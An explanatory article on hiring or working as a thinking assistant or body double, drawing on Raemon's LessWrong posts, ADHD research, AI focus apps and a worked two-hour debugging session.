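# Thinking Assistants and Body Doubling for Researchers: Raemon's Proposal and Its Trials

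## What a thinking assistant does and where the idea came from

A thinking assistant is a person paid to watch someone else work, keep them on task and prompt them to reflect on how they are thinking. The client is usually someone who spends long unsupervised hours on hard mental work, such as a researcher or a programmer. The two may work in the same room, or the client may share their screen over a video call.

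Raemon, a moderator and team member at LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, proposed the role on 23 December 2024 in a post called "Hire (or Become) a Thinking Assistant". He had been an organiser in the LessWrong community since 2011, and that autumn he had published a long piece on metacognition, which means noticing and steering one's own thinking. He argued that people focus better and notice more about their own thinking when someone watches them and asks the occasional question. Since this takes a person's time, it can be a job, and he thought more people should take it up. This account is based on Raemon's follow-up post, *Bodydouble / Thinking Assistant matchmaking*, and his separate comments. In the follow-up he calls the practice "basically the biggest productivity effect size I know of", judging from his own working days.

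His assistants mostly do check-ins, which are brief, regular questions about whether the client is doing what they mean to do. Between check-ins, an assistant can do their own work. When a problem needs closer attention, the client can ask for active assistance, in which the assistant follows the problem, asks questions about it and suggests a next step.

### Body doubling

The "bodydouble" in the follow-up's title is an older idea: a person whose presence helps someone else start or continue a task, without helping with the task itself. Body doubling is popular among people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), many of whom find it hard to begin dull tasks or stay with them. *Could a Body Double Help You Increase Your Productivity?* (2025), an article from the American ADHD organisation CHADD, describes the double as a friend or partner who works at the same time, in the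 room or over video.

Linda Anderson, a coach for adults with ADHD, explains in *The ADHD Body Double* (1996) how she came to name the body double. The Attention Deficit Disorder Association republished the piece in 2025 with later additions. Her client David, a retired corporate vice-president, ran three businesses from a tidy home office but could not stay on track. Anderson changed his storage and scheduling, but the problem continued. His wife, who ran her own business from the same house, tried giving him advice, and they agreed that it didn't work. Then David admitted, with some embarrassment, that he sometimes got more done if she just sat in a chair nearby. Anderson had seen the same thing in other clients.

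Her instructions for choosing a double strictly require someone who will sit, read or knit without engaging, because supervising another person or coping with their interruptions takes energy away from the task. A thinking assistant, by contrast, is paid to engage. Paying a double is not new, though. David occasionally hired temporary office staff, who sometimes did office work and sometimes simply kept him company.

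Tessa Eagle and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, surveyed 220 people about how, when and why they use body doubles. According to the summary in *You Are Not Alone* (Ara, Rahim and colleagues, 2025), respondents said a double helps them start, continue or finish a task by keeping them company, making the task feel less overwhelming and applying a little social pressure. The survey records why people believe body doubling helps them. Testing whether it does requires experiments, and Ara and colleagues judged the earlier ones inconclusive.

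Eagle and colleagues used the survey to build a two-dimensional model, which *A Roadmap of Mixed Reality Body Doubling for Adults with ADHD* (Tan, Hegemann and Gerken, 2026) describes and extends. The first dimension, time and space, ranges from two people working in the same room at the same time to someone working alongside a "study with me" video that a stranger recorded months ago. The second dimension, mutuality, ranges from ambient company to active accountability. Strangers in a café who don't know they are helping anyone are near the ambient end, while a partner who knows what you planned to do and will ask whether you did it is near the accountability end.

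A video call is hard to place on the first dimension because the participants share a time but not a place. Tan and colleagues therefore treat time and space separately. Raemon's remote assistants watch a shared screen live, so they count as same time, different place. On mutuality, they are close to the accountability end. The relationship is also one-sided, unlike in ordinary body doubling, because the assistant sees the client's screen and asks about the client's plans, but the client does not do the same. Once the assistant starts asking about the substance of the problem, the work goes beyond the definition of a body double.

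### One bug, several kinds of help

Suppose a researcher's experiment gives a different result each time she runs it, though nothing in the code should be random. She has been looking for the bug for fifty minutes, but she had planned to spend the afternoon writing up another result that doesn't depend on this experiment.

If a silent body double sits beside her with a book, she may well stay at her desk longer and read less news. But she will probably keep working on the bug, since the double knows nothing about the write-up and wouldn't mention it anyway.

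A tutor helps a researcher by knowing something she doesn't. He might explain that some graphics processors add numbers in a varying order, which causes tiny rounding differences that grow. She would leave with knowledge she can use again.

A pair programmer shares the code and the job of fixing it. In *Two's a Crowd*, Pimenova, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 professional software developers with ADHD and found pair programming quite distinct from body doubling in practice. Body doubles work on separate tasks, while a pair programmer's actions directly shape what the other person does next. Eleven of the 14 stressed that partners should agree on a plan before typing, or look at one screen together so that both focus on the same line. The researcher's pair programming partner would read the suspect function with her and probably propose a test.

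A personal assistant would handle her other tasks, such as answering the email that arrived at two o'clock or booking a machine for the evening, and leave the bug to her.

The thinking assistant can start without understanding the code, just by asking, "Is this what you meant to be working on?" If the researcher says no, closes the file and turns to the write-up, the session has gone well even though the bug is still there. If she says yes, the assistant can move to active assistance and ask what she has ruled out so far, or what she would expect to see if the fault were in the data.

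The researcher may also give the assistant a rule she has written for herself. A trigger-action plan, or TAP, has the form "if I notice X, I do Y". For example, she might plan to stop after half an hour on one bug and list the possible causes before she touches the code again. With most of his assistants, Raemon was responsible for writing the plans, and they alerted him when his situation seemed to match one. A prompt tree extends this idea to a written set of if-then questions that tells the assistant what to ask in which situation.

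These roles overlap in practice. Raemon has given his assistants small tasks that were easy to outsource, which is a personal assistant's work, and his first request for help allowed for a good deal of tutoring.

### From cognitive assistants to thinking assistants

That request was a comment asking for "cognitive assistants". Raemon wanted someone to sit next to him, notice when he did not seem to be doing the best thing he could, and check in. He was also interested in more advanced assistants with a particular skill, such as coding, quantitative reasoning, writing or research taste, who could teach him as they went. He hoped to build a large list of names for himself and people he knew. At first he had in mind people living in Berkeley, but he then decided the work could perhaps be remote.

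One reader replied that it sounded like pair programming with the programming made optional. Another split the job into two abilities, communicating well and knowing the subject. People would broadly agree on who is patient and clear, but how useful subject knowledge is depends on the client, since someone who can help a beginner may have nothing to offer an expert. This complicates a shared list of assistants, at least for the advanced versions of the role. It matters less for check-ins, where the researcher with the bug needs somebody attentive and can do without a specialist.

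In a later comment, Raemon reported his first tries with two assistants, on scattered single days rather than for weeks at a time. Unlike most people who use body doubling, he wanted a "thinking-assistant" more than a productivity aid. The assistant would take notes on what he was doing, see where he got stuck and talk problems through with him, so that he would think better as well as work harder. (Simon Berens, who had people sit behind him and watch him work for a month, mainly wanted to be more productive.) The main effect so far was that Raemon stayed in what he called "strategic" mode. Part of the assistants' job was to keep track of his larger goals and notice when he was getting tunnel vision. He did not know whether the effect would last over weeks, and he found the arrangement fairly expensive.

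In later trials, four people who had written to Raemon after the December post each worked with him, and he thought all four were a net help.

It is harder to check whether a researcher is thinking better than whether she is working longer. If the assistant's question leads her to stop working on her bug after fifty minutes, a log of time spent on that task would record a lapse, even if stopping was the right decision.

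### Why it might work

The explanations for how thinking assistants might help are hypotheses drawn from writing about body doubling and from clients' self-reports. None is based on a test with thinking assistants. Psychologists call the effect of other people's presence on task performance "social facilitation", but the term doesn't explain why the effect occurs.

The most common explanation for why body doubling works is accountability to another person. Ainge (2025), writing for the British Psychological Society, connects it with research showing that people are less willing to disappoint people they know. Raemon similarly thinks that, for many clients, much of the benefit comes from the presence of "a real live human they can disappoint." Some of the effect may come before the work starts because, as CHADD points out, an appointment with a double forces a person to pick a project and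 set aside time for it.

Accountability can't be the only reason body doubling helps, however, if Eagle's respondents are right that "study with me" videos help them, because a viewer can't let down someone in a recording. Michael Manos, a behavioural health specialist, says in Cleveland Clinic's *What Is ‘Body Doubling’ and Can It Help With ADHD?* that people copy the behaviour they see, so a person working calmly nearby makes calm work easier. That would explain why the videos help, but it would be a weaker explanation for an assistant whose visible activity is watching the client.

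Being watched can also be uncomfortable. Pimenova and colleagues interviewed a developer with 25 years in the industry who liked his teammates and saw the value of body doubling, but did not want them to watch him work. He traced this to a childhood sense of doing things wrong in front of others. A hired outsider might be easier to work in front of because they have no say in anyone's promotion, but most of the developers interviewed preferred partners they already knew.

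A second hypothesis is that an observer notices drift sooner. A researcher who has spent fifty minutes on a bug is unlikely to notice the time because her attention is on the bug. The assistant has a clock and a note of the afternoon's plan. Manos calls body doubling "external executive functioning" and compares it to having an administrative assistant follow you around all day. Executive functions are the mental abilities people use to plan, start and stay with a task. If this were all that mattered, software that displayed the same question every ten minutes should work nearly as well. Raemon partly agrees. He thinks an AI could handle the basic task for people who are not too distracted and only need a reminder.

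A less obvious way an assistant may help is by relieving working memory, the small amount a person can keep in mind at once. In *Some principles of using Thinking Assistants*, Raemon describes working on a confusing problem that takes up all of his. Exactly the right question then directs his attention to an important place, while the wrong one annoys and overloads him. An assistant who keeps the list of causes already ruled out gives the researcher room to think about the next one. Asking her at that moment how the write-up is going may make her lose her train of thought, which is also Anderson's argument for silence. Raemon finds that some assistants do hit on the right question by intuition, but he doesn't think a client can rely on it, so he favours writing the prompts down in advance.

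The last hypothesis is about talking. Programmers use "rubber-ducking" to mean explaining a problem aloud to a listener, traditionally a rubber duck on the desk, to understand it better themselves. In the comments on *Bodydouble / Thinking Assistant matchmaking*, a reader working on germline engineering asked for people to chat with about biology at short notice. When asked whether these people needed a background in biology or could just act as rubber ducks, the reader wanted to try rubber-ducking.

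Pimenova and colleagues found something similar among the developers they studied, who moved from confusion to active problem-solving when they explained their thinking to a partner. Those partners were fellow programmers, though, and two of the developers also valued them for catching obvious mistakes. The researcher with the unstable experiment can hire almost anyone who listens well if explaining is what helps most, but she needs someone who can read her code if the corrections matter more.

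## Hiring an assistant, or working as one

Raemon has worked with assistants in person and over a shared screen. The in-person assistant was good but harder to schedule. The four he tried after the December post were all remote contractors who watched his screen on Zoom, and he began working regularly with one of them, mainly because that person's free hours best matched his needs. A client who wants an assistant in the room can choose only among people who live nearby and are free, so it is usually more practical to start with a shared screen.

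Working in person has its own advantages, though. The developers with ADHD whom Pimenova and colleagues interviewed preferred in-person sessions for emotional support and remote, timed ones for getting work done. An assistant in the room can also see the client pick up a phone. Two of the developers stressed that non-disclosure agreements and data rules severely restrict screen sharing. One of them, who sometimes drifts while browsing, wished for something like a neighbour who could see her screen but not exactly what she was doing. A researcher with unpublished results or patient records is in much the same position. She could have an assistant sit across the table and ask their question every ten minutes without reading her work, but the assistant would have to take her word for the answer.

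### How much help to buy, and from whom

Hiring an assistant for check-ins is safer than hiring one for help with thinking, because check-ins still work when the two people are fairly mismatched. Raemon found that some assistants' foreign accents made it harder to talk problems through, but those assistants were still pretty good at checking in every ten minutes. He had them write down the bad habits he seemed to be falling into, which worked decently.

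Active assistance is harder to find. In *Bodydouble / Thinking Assistant matchmaking*, Raemon calls letting someone take part in his thinking "a delicate operation", and he estimates that about 1.5 of the five people he had worked with had the right chemistry and skills for it from the start. This rate is one client's impression of five people, but if it held elsewhere, a client who tried three assistants would have roughly a two-in-three chance of finding one who could help proactively straight away.

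Some people may not want even the lighter version during their hardest work. One developer told Pimenova and colleagues that the only distraction he could have while coding deeply was minimal music.

Unlike a hired stranger, a colleague already knows the project and probably works under the same confidentiality agreement. One developer said that the co-workers who kept him on task were the ones he liked and trusted to have good input. But colleagues also form opinions of each other. The developers felt they had to keep up a professional persona, and some were afraid to ask clarifying questions, though another developer considered such questions vital for avoiding larger mistakes. Several also worried about disturbing their partners. Hiring an assistant should at least ease that worry, since interruptions are part of the job.

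A friend or relative may be enough for someone who only wants company. One developer works alongside her sister in 25-minute blocks, and they talk about how it went during five-minute breaks. The arrangement is free, but it depends on both of them having work to do at the same time. Software costs little and is available at any hour, but it has limits, which are discussed below.

### Trial sessions and two rates of pay

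Because so much depends on chemistry, Raemon recommends one or two sessions with each of several people, mostly to get a feel for them, before arranging anything longer. He tells new assistants that his plans change often, that he prefers to avoid big commitments, and that the first couple of hours are a test of whether they work well together.

He also suggests starting with low expectations and a low rate, then raising the rate if things go well. He learned this from starting high and sometimes having to tell an assistant that the sessions weren't worth what he had been paying, which he found awkward. The advice suits the client better than the assistant, who earns the lower rate in the early sessions, when they have the most to learn. An assistant with other offers could reasonably ask what the rate will be if the trial succeeds.

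Raemon also suggests paying separate rates for check-ins and active assistance. The client pays the lower rate by default and "upgrades" for as long as a hard problem lasts. He gives no figures, but at hypothetical rates of $20 an hour for check-ins and $50 for active assistance, a four-hour afternoon with half an hour of active help would cost $95, compared with $200 at the higher rate throughout. The assistant also knows from the upgrade when to put their own work away.

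### What the assistant needs

The basic job requires staying alert through long stretches when nothing happens, asking simple questions, and accepting "not now" as an answer. Judging when to interrupt takes longer to learn, and an assistant has to learn it again with each client.

One reader of Raemon's first request pointed out that subject knowledge is worth more to some clients than to others, and so suggested that a shared list state the level of client each assistant can help. The reader saw nothing wrong with being useful only to beginners, because any large group probably has more beginners than experts.

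More expertise isn't always better. Pimenova and colleagues argue that when a senior developer works at their own speed, a junior partner can miss the chance to learn, and their interviewees looked for partners whose skills complemented their own. AI tools can make it even harder for a partner to keep up. One developer described a session in which her partner kept giving instructions to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and switching screens while she tried to work out what was happening. An assistant who hands the client's problem to an AI agent without explaining could also leave the client unable to follow.

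Availability also matters, because people can schedule check-ins a week ahead but can't plan when they will get stuck. The reader working on germline engineering couldn't predict when they would need a conversation. Another reader, an AI alignment researcher, wanted help between 10:30 and 14:30 Central European Summer Time, with an hour's break. For an assistant in California, that shift would begin at 1:30 a.m. An assistant who is already at a desk, doing work they can put down, can take such requests more easily than one who must keep those hours free without pay.

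### Whether it can be a living

The title of Raemon's December post invited readers to become thinking assistants as well as hire them, and there is some evidence that others want this help too. He connected one assistant with a second client, who reported using this kind of help for 10 to 15 hours a week and finding it very helpful. Three such clients would fill a working week if their schedules didn't conflict. Raemon has also offered to send people his notes on various assistants' strengths, and he opened the comments of *Bodydouble / Thinking Assistant matchmaking* to anyone looking for an assistant or for work as one.

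The requests there are less encouraging as a source of income. The germline engineering reader had a very small budget and welcomed volunteers. The alignment researcher wanted to try the idea, which is not a commitment to regular work. Raemon himself hires piecemeal. All this demand comes from one online community whose members already take an unusual interest in how they think, and nobody appears to have counted how many people make a living from the work, if any do.

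For now, being a thinking assistant looks more like a side job than a career. Check-ins suit a side job well because the assistant can study, write or do other paid work between questions. Active assistance is more plausible as a career because it pays more and good assistants seem scarce. But clients buy it only for the occasional hard problem, so a full-time specialist would need many clients, or a few with many hard problems.

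### A matching app

Raemon would like someone to build what he calls an "Uber-for-FocusMate". Focusmate pairs people for timed work sessions over video, and the proposed app would let a client find a partner on a whim instead of booking one. It would need enough clients and partners for somebody suitable to be free at any moment. Raemon considered building it himself but had too much else going on, and he thinks it would take an entrepreneur's full-time effort.

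He expects ratings to be one of the main difficulties. On most apps people feel bad about leaving fewer than five stars, so nearly everyone gets a high score. The problem would be worse for assistants because complaints are usually about small personality frictions that might not bother another client. A client who found an assistant's voice slightly grating, or felt hurried by their questions, is unlikely to say so in public when the assistant did nothing wrong.

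Raemon's alternative is to display how many different people have hired an assistant more than three times or so. Rehiring costs money, so it is better evidence of satisfaction than a star rating, and nobody has to write anything unkind. The threshold also excludes clients who stopped after one or two trial sessions. But the number would partly measure convenience. Raemon kept one of four helpful assistants mainly because of that assistant's hours, so the other three might have looked worse on his app than they deserved. Newcomers would also start at zero, so the app would need a way to get them their first few clients.

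Pimenova and colleagues propose matching software because some developers want company but are too anxious to ask for it. They suggest pairing people automatically by type of task and expected length, and they advise against matching on personal qualities because people may start tailoring their behavior to the algorithm. Automatic pairing would get a session started but wouldn't do much about chemistry, which Raemon thinks matters a lot, so trial sessions would probably still be needed.

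### Whether software can do the job

One reader of the matchmaking post thought the work seemed superficial enough, at least in some cases, for AI to do. Raemon grants that AI could handle reminders, and he thought a talking chatbot with passable advice about thinking was hard but doable. He still thought it mattered to have a human to disappoint, and better models don't change that, because it doesn't depend on how much the assistant knows.

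Pimenova and colleagues, in interviews from September 2026, spoke with 14 developers who worked in the United States, had between one and 25 years in the industry, and had diagnosed or self-identified ADHD. Ten viewed AI tools positively. They described less anxiety about being judged, and one said he probably felt better about pair programming with an AI than with a human, because the AI didn't break his flow with small talk. When they worked with people, they had to guard their reputations and show their screens.

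The possibility of disappointing someone keeps some people at work and stops others from asking for help. It can have both effects on the same person on different days. The interviews can't show which effect is larger. The developers interviewed were also most familiar with coding agents such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, which write code but don't check whether anyone is on task.

The developers still wanted some things from people. They trusted humans to verify important code, because an AI tool bears no responsibility when it fails. One said that an AI suggesting a break would clearly just be placating him. Another compared AI agents to a very fast car with no bird's-eye view of the route, and said, "A human would ask you, 'Why are you going this way?'" Asking that is very close to what a thinking assistant does, and it becomes more useful as the agents get faster.

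*State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with software closer to the assistant's basic job. The user types what they intend to do and answers up to two clarifying questions. Every two seconds, a language model compares the screen with that intention and scores the mismatch from 0 to 1. If the user seems to have drifted, the program shows a gentle notice that they can dismiss. Twenty-two people spent one week with this program, one with a simple reminder that took no account of what they were doing, and one with software that only logged their activity, in random order.

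Participants were off task 10.4% of the time with the AI program and 16.6% with the simple reminder. A language model measured this using the same kind of score that triggered the notices, so the difference may overstate the program's benefit. But participants also rated their own focus higher with the AI (3.74 out of 5) than with the reminder (3.34) or logging alone (2.90). About half of the AI's gain over logging also appeared with the simple reminder, which suggests that stating an intention accounts for much of the benefit. The AI also interrupted people more, and nine of the 22 participants complained about disruption or extra load.

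Half of the participants said they felt cared for or managed by the program, and individual participants compared it to a secretary, a parent and a one-on-one manager. That counts against the strongest version of Raemon's argument, though the experiment lasted only a week, so novelty may have affected the responses, and it had no human assistant for comparison. The program also accepted the stated intention without questioning it. If the researcher from the earlier example had typed "fix the experiment", her fifty minutes on the bug would have counted as excellent focus.

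Similar products are already on sale. The Hustle's *Easily distracted?* describes Fomi, an $8-a-month Mac app that compares the screen with what the user has said they are working on. The Jerusalem Post reports that the screen glows green during work and yellow when a distraction looms, and that virtual tomatoes splatter across it if the user really slacks off. Jiang's *iPromise* presents the Mac app of the same name, which Jiang made, explicitly as body doubling with an AI "witness". These apps are less private than the absence of a human observer might suggest. Jiang says that iPromise sends what is on the screen directly to whichever AI company the user chooses.

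Two other screen-watching tools are closer to personal assistants. *Codex Chronicle and Screen-Context Memories* (2026) dates OpenAI's Chronicle to 20 April 2026. Chronicle records the screen to give a coding agent context about the user's work. Holovnova (2026), in *Plug-in AI assistant watches your every move to take over your workday*, describes Violoop, a device that observes a person's routine to carry it out for them. These tools may shorten the client's list of tasks, but they don't determine which task the client should be doing.

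The closest AI counterpart to an active assistant is still a proposal. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes "reflection scaffolding", an AI coach that asks probing questions, pushes back where that would help and agrees on follow-up check-ins with the user. It notes that ordinary chatbots can already do some of this. A client could give a chatbot their plan for the day and ask to be questioned about it, but they would have to remember to open the chat, and people absorbed in the wrong task tend to forget.

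Overlord, an AI "accountability partner", addresses the problem of stakes most directly. In one example from its launch text on Y Combinator's site, a user must begin a two-hour focus session within 15 minutes of reaching the office. If they quit, or spend more than ten minutes distracted or inactive, the software charges them $5 and texts their co-founder, so they still risk disappointing a person even though an AI monitors them.

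## Running a session: check-ins, prompts and notes

Before a first session, Raemon has each new assistant read a shared Google document about how he works. One tab gives context, such as the strategies he wants the assistant to know. Another is his journal, with his plans and general thoughts about what to do. The assistant adds a page of observations, both moment to moment and over longer stretches. Another tab lists "metastrategies", general ways to decide how to tackle a problem. The assistant can paste one into whatever file Raemon has open, so he can read it when he reaches it without having to answer anyone.

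After that they start working, and he explains things as they go. By default the assistant watches him code, plan or write, and occasionally shows that they're still paying attention, without interrupting. Staying attentive can be hard, and one of the developers Pimenova and colleagues interviewed sometimes lost focus while passively observing a partner. Raemon thinks that taking notes helps an assistant feel involved and notice patterns.

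The notes may help the client too, especially after a break. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed 10,000 recorded sessions by 85 programmers and found that coding began within a minute in only 10% of them. *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* describes a lab experiment in which programmers returning to a task were twice as successful when they could see an automatic record of their recent activity as when they relied on notes. An assistant's log ("changed the data loader, reran, no difference") is a rougher version of such a record, and the client doesn't have to stop work to write it.

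Some clients want a stricter arrangement. Nixon (2019), in *productivity coach*, describes hiring someone to sit beside him. Every hour, they filled in a spreadsheet with his goal, the first small steps, and the exact websites and applications he could use. They then went through a checklist to make sure he had earplugs in with headphones over them, his phone off and out of reach, and the wifi off if possible. If Nixon picked up his phone, wandered about or started a snack, the coach put a hand on his shoulder and asked, "is this in line with the goal you set?"

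That works best when the client can tell an hour ahead what counts as work. A researcher following an unexpected result may need a website that wasn't on the list. Nixon's two-minute review is easier to adopt. After each session he rated his focus from 1 to 10, estimated how much of the time he had spent on the task, and recorded whether he had met the goal. If a distraction kept coming back, he and the coach made a simple plan to prevent it.

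### The check-in

In Raemon's procedure, the assistant says, "Checking in?" If Raemon says "ok", the assistant asks whether he is working on what he means to work on. If he says "no", the assistant leaves him alone. If he doesn't respond, the assistant waits 30 to 60 seconds and asks again more forcefully, but still accepts a "no".

The opening question lets the client keep a train of thought by answering with one word. If the client says nothing, the assistant tries again, because the client could be absorbed in either a proof or a news article. Even a shared screen doesn't always show which. Raemon sometimes switched tasks in ways that were hard to see, so he wanted his assistants to ask more often whether he had. He also wanted them to press harder when he was switching a lot or doing something at odds with his goals for the day.

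Raemon's first few remote assistants checked in every five minutes. By the time he wrote *Bodydouble / Thinking Assistant matchmaking*, the interval was ten minutes. The client who uses this kind of help for 10 to 15 hours a week has kept to about five minutes. At each check-in, the assistant asks what the client is doing and whether they endorse it. If the client doesn't endorse it, or if something is taking too long, they ask the assistant for a one- or two-minute timer to wrap it up. This gives them time to finish a sentence or save a file, but keeps them from continuing for another quarter of an hour.

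### What the questions cost

Suppose each check-in takes 20 seconds. In a two-hour session, checking in every ten minutes means 12 check-ins, which take 4 minutes, or 3.3% of the session. Checking in every five minutes means 24, which take 8 minutes, or 6.7%. The client also needs time to refocus after each check-in. If that takes a minute, the totals rise to 16 and 32 minutes.

However, the shorter interval catches drift sooner. A client who drifts at a random moment will wait five minutes on average for the next question in a ten-minute routine, and two and a half in a five-minute one. The shorter interval therefore saves about two and a half minutes per lapse but adds four minutes of answering over two hours, so it saves time overall for someone who drifts at least twice in that period. If regaining the thread after each question takes a minute, they would have to drift at least seven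 times. Ten minutes seems a sensible starting interval, with five for easily distracted clients or for work that is easy to resume after an interruption.

A minute per check-in may be too optimistic for difficult work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) summarises research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture and security tasks. If every check-in took ten minutes to recover from, 12 of them would fill the whole two hours, and clients would be unlikely to come back. An ordinary check-in must take up much less time than that, perhaps because it is short, expected and easy to refuse. But a single badly timed one that takes up ten minutes outweighs the time spent answering all 12, so choosing the moment well matters more than reducing the number of questions.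 The same paper cites a study of 17 developers in which interrupting oneself could be more disruptive than being interrupted by someone or something else, so a check-in may be less disruptive than the twenty minutes of reading news that it prevents.

Timing matters even for short interruptions. Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2025), in *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, had 48 psychology students work through a fixed series of six quick number-sorting tasks, which they expected the students to remember as two groups of three. Sometimes a letter-sorting task interrupted them for two or four seconds. Students found it harder to resume when the interruption came before the third task than when it came before the second or fourth. The fourth task began a new group, so this partly supports the idea that people cope better with interruptions between chunks of work. The support is only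 partial because interruptions before the second task, which was within a group, were also less disruptive.

A study of real work supports this. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 15 professional developers spent five days with an AI assistant that offered unprompted suggestions about their code. They took up 52% of the offers that appeared just after a commit, when a programmer saves finished work to the project's history. They dismissed 62% of the offers that appeared just after they had turned down an AI edit. The offers differed in content as well as timing, and people may be ruder to a pop-up than to a person. Still, a human assistant can easily wait to ask a question until the client commits some code, starts a long run or reaches for their coffee.

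The interval between check-ins should therefore be approximate. Pimenova and colleagues found that rigid timers could break their interviewees' concentration, and they suggest that developers take breaks while waiting for an AI agent to finish. Those waits would suit check-ins too.

### Writing the prompts together

Raemon's first principle for active assistance is that the client and the assistant should write a prompt tree together and keep revising it. The assistant then chooses from phrases the client has already agreed might help. Raemon's draft begins with general questions. The assistant asks "Are you tired?" and, if he is, whether a nap, a walk or caffeine would work. The assistant also asks "Are you oriented?" and then whether he needs momentum or clarity. By default, he spends about ten minutes on clarity at least once a day. If he has trouble focusing, the assistant asks whether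 a brief action could move another project forward.

The second principle is that prompts should be very easy to answer. "What are you confused by?" fails because a client who could say what was confusing them would already have partly resolved it. Raemon's reply is "I dunno, that's the problem". He says that spelling out a confusion in full sometimes helps, but usually not while he is still working through it. "Are you confused right now?" is a little better because he can answer yes or no, but he still has to stop and decide whether what he feels counts as confusion.

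"Do you know what to do next?" is about an action, so the researcher can answer at once. A "no" is also useful, because both people then know it is time to stop and plan. "Have you tried more than 2 things to figure this out?" only requires counting. Some prompts need no reply and may still nudge the researcher's attention in the right direction.

Several questions in Raemon's draft break his own rule. "What questions do you not know the answer to?" is as open as the one he rejects, and "Where would a smart programmer look to find the most useful information?" isn't much easier. They probably belong in a pause, when the client has stopped typing and has attention to spare. The assistant also has to choose prompts carefully, since Raemon finds more than a couple too distracting. Even with a written tree, the assistant needs some intuition to tell which branch applies.

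Trigger-action plans rely less on the assistant's judgement. "That's half an hour" reminds the client of their own decision, so it is easier to say and to hear than "I think you're wasting your time". The client can still refuse, and can rewrite a bad rule afterwards. But a plan covers only the situations its author foresaw.

### Two hours on a bug

Suppose the researcher with the unstable experiment sets aside nine to eleven the next morning for the bug, with an assistant watching her screen. In the shared document, she writes that she wants to find out why the runs disagree and will return to her write-up at eleven whatever happens. The assistant asks whether she is oriented. She isn't quite, so she spends ten minutes listing what she knows.

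At 9:10 the assistant says, "Checking in?" The researcher says ok and confirms that she is working on the bug. At 9:20 she is answering messages about a conference. She doesn't think she should be doing that, so she asks for a two-minute timer and finishes her reply. At 9:30 she doesn't answer. The assistant waits 45 seconds and asks again a little louder. She says "no", and the assistant makes a note of it.

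By 9:40 she has spent half an hour in the code, and the assistant reminds her of her rule to stop at that point and list the possible causes. She lists two, both of which she has already tried several times. She asks for active assistance, which is charged at the higher rate if they have agreed on two rates. The assistant turns to Raemon's debugging prompts and asks whether the problem is consistent or intermittent. She starts to say that every run is different, then realises that most differ only slightly and about one in three is far off.

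So the large errors are intermittent, and the tree has a branch for that. One question on it is whether she can cause an error, and she can't. Another is whether the logs look different when something is wrong, which she hasn't checked. The tree also includes the question of whether a language model could help, so she has a coding agent compare the logs from good and bad runs and gets a glass of water while it works.

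The researcher finds that two data files load in the opposite order in the bad runs. The assistant reads out the next prompt, "Is it a race condition?", which means a fault where the result depends on which of two simultaneous processes finishes first. The researcher knows the term, though the assistant may not. By 10:20 she has fixed the order and started ten new runs, which will take half an hour. The assistant asks whether the researcher could move another project forward in the meantime, and she drafts the first paragraph of her write-up.

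At 10:50 the runs agree except in the last few decimal places. The researcher suspects rounding, but investigating would take time from the write-up, so she writes a question for a colleague in her journal. Then she reads in the assistant's notes that she reran the program four times before she opened a log. She now plans to read the log whenever she has rerun something twice without learning anything.

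Few bugs are this easy to fix. If the logs had matched, the assistant would have moved to the next prompt and asked whether old stored data was causing the problem. By eleven, she might have ruled out some causes without finding a fix.

### When sessions go wrong

New assistants' most common mistake is timing their questions badly, since they can't yet know how a particular client looks when stuck. If the questions come too often, the client keeps saying "no", sounds irritated or takes a while to start typing again. If they come too rarely, the assistant's notes will show long stretches in which the client repeats the same ideas without progress. Raemon tells assistants to adjust sharply in both directions. After an unhelpful interruption, they should try speaking up half as often or half as loudly. If the client later seems stuck, they should try twice as often or twice as loudly, until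 the two of them settle into a rhythm. Large adjustments reach the right interval quickly. An assistant who starts with five minutes between questions can get to twenty by doubling the gap twice, whereas adding a minute at a time would take fifteen steps. The client also notices a change that large and can say whether it helped.

Awkwardness is harder to spot because both people tend to hide it. The client puts off giving an instruction, or the assistant softens the check-in until it is easy to ignore. Simon Berens felt bad asking his assistants to do chores he had mentioned in the job advertisement, and later resolved to state his expectations more clearly. The main remedy is to agree on the wording in advance. If "Checking in?" is the prompt written in the shared document, it isn't pushy for the assistant to say it or rude for the client to answer "no".

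Exhaustion may not show until after the assistant leaves. A reader of *Bodydouble / Thinking Assistant matchmaking* reported that body doubling greatly increased their productivity the handful of times they tried it, but they always crashed fairly badly after finishing the task, or sometimes just the session. They thought forcing themselves to focus drained their general ability to do things, and they didn't know how to fix it.

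Someone replied that body doubling sometimes gave them extra hours of focus with no downside. At other times, it mostly moved their focused hours to the start of the day, and then they crashed. They usually still preferred this, because concentrated focus let them do tasks with more steps and more to keep track of. A researcher might finish a proof in four focused hours in a row, for example, but not in four scattered over a day.

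A client who crashes after a session can at least put the hardest multi-step task first and leave the evening free. Shorter sessions and real breaks might also help. Pimenova and colleagues' interviewees used shared breaks to get mental distance from a problem, and one found a five-minute chat with a colleague a real relief from stress. If the crashes continue, the client should log the whole day, because a log of the session alone would show a gain even if the client lost as many hours that afternoon.

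## Whether it works: trials, experiments and cost

There appears to be no controlled experiment on thinking assistants. The evidence comes from people who hired someone to watch them work and wrote about it, and from laboratory experiments on body doubles and audiences. Some who hired a watcher say they became about four times as productive. In the experiments, the effect ranged from none to a gain of about 30%.

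### A month of being watched

Simon Berens had tried website blockers, habit trackers and Focusmate, but his calendar was too chaotic for regular sessions. He advertised on Craigslist for people to sit behind him up to 16 hours a day for a month, in shifts starting at 7 a.m. Only a third of the people he arranged to interview turned up. He chose three, with two more as backups.

The assistants rarely had to correct him. With someone behind him, he never opened Twitter, and he went straight from one task to the next when he would normally have dawdled. He felt more productive after a check-in, but the assistants struggled to word their questions without sounding aggressive. Eventually one of them asked, "What are you working on?", and he decided that was a good way to check in.

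Berens logged his computer time with tracking software. By his adjusted figures, he had about 2.8 times as many productive hours a week during the experiment as after it, and his unproductive hours were lower by a factor of 3.1. He concluded that the assistants had tripled his productivity.

The weeks after the experiment are a poor comparison, though. Berens tested positive for Covid the day after it ended. He then stayed up all night at a hackathon, which ended what was left of his routine, and he mostly stopped tracking his time.

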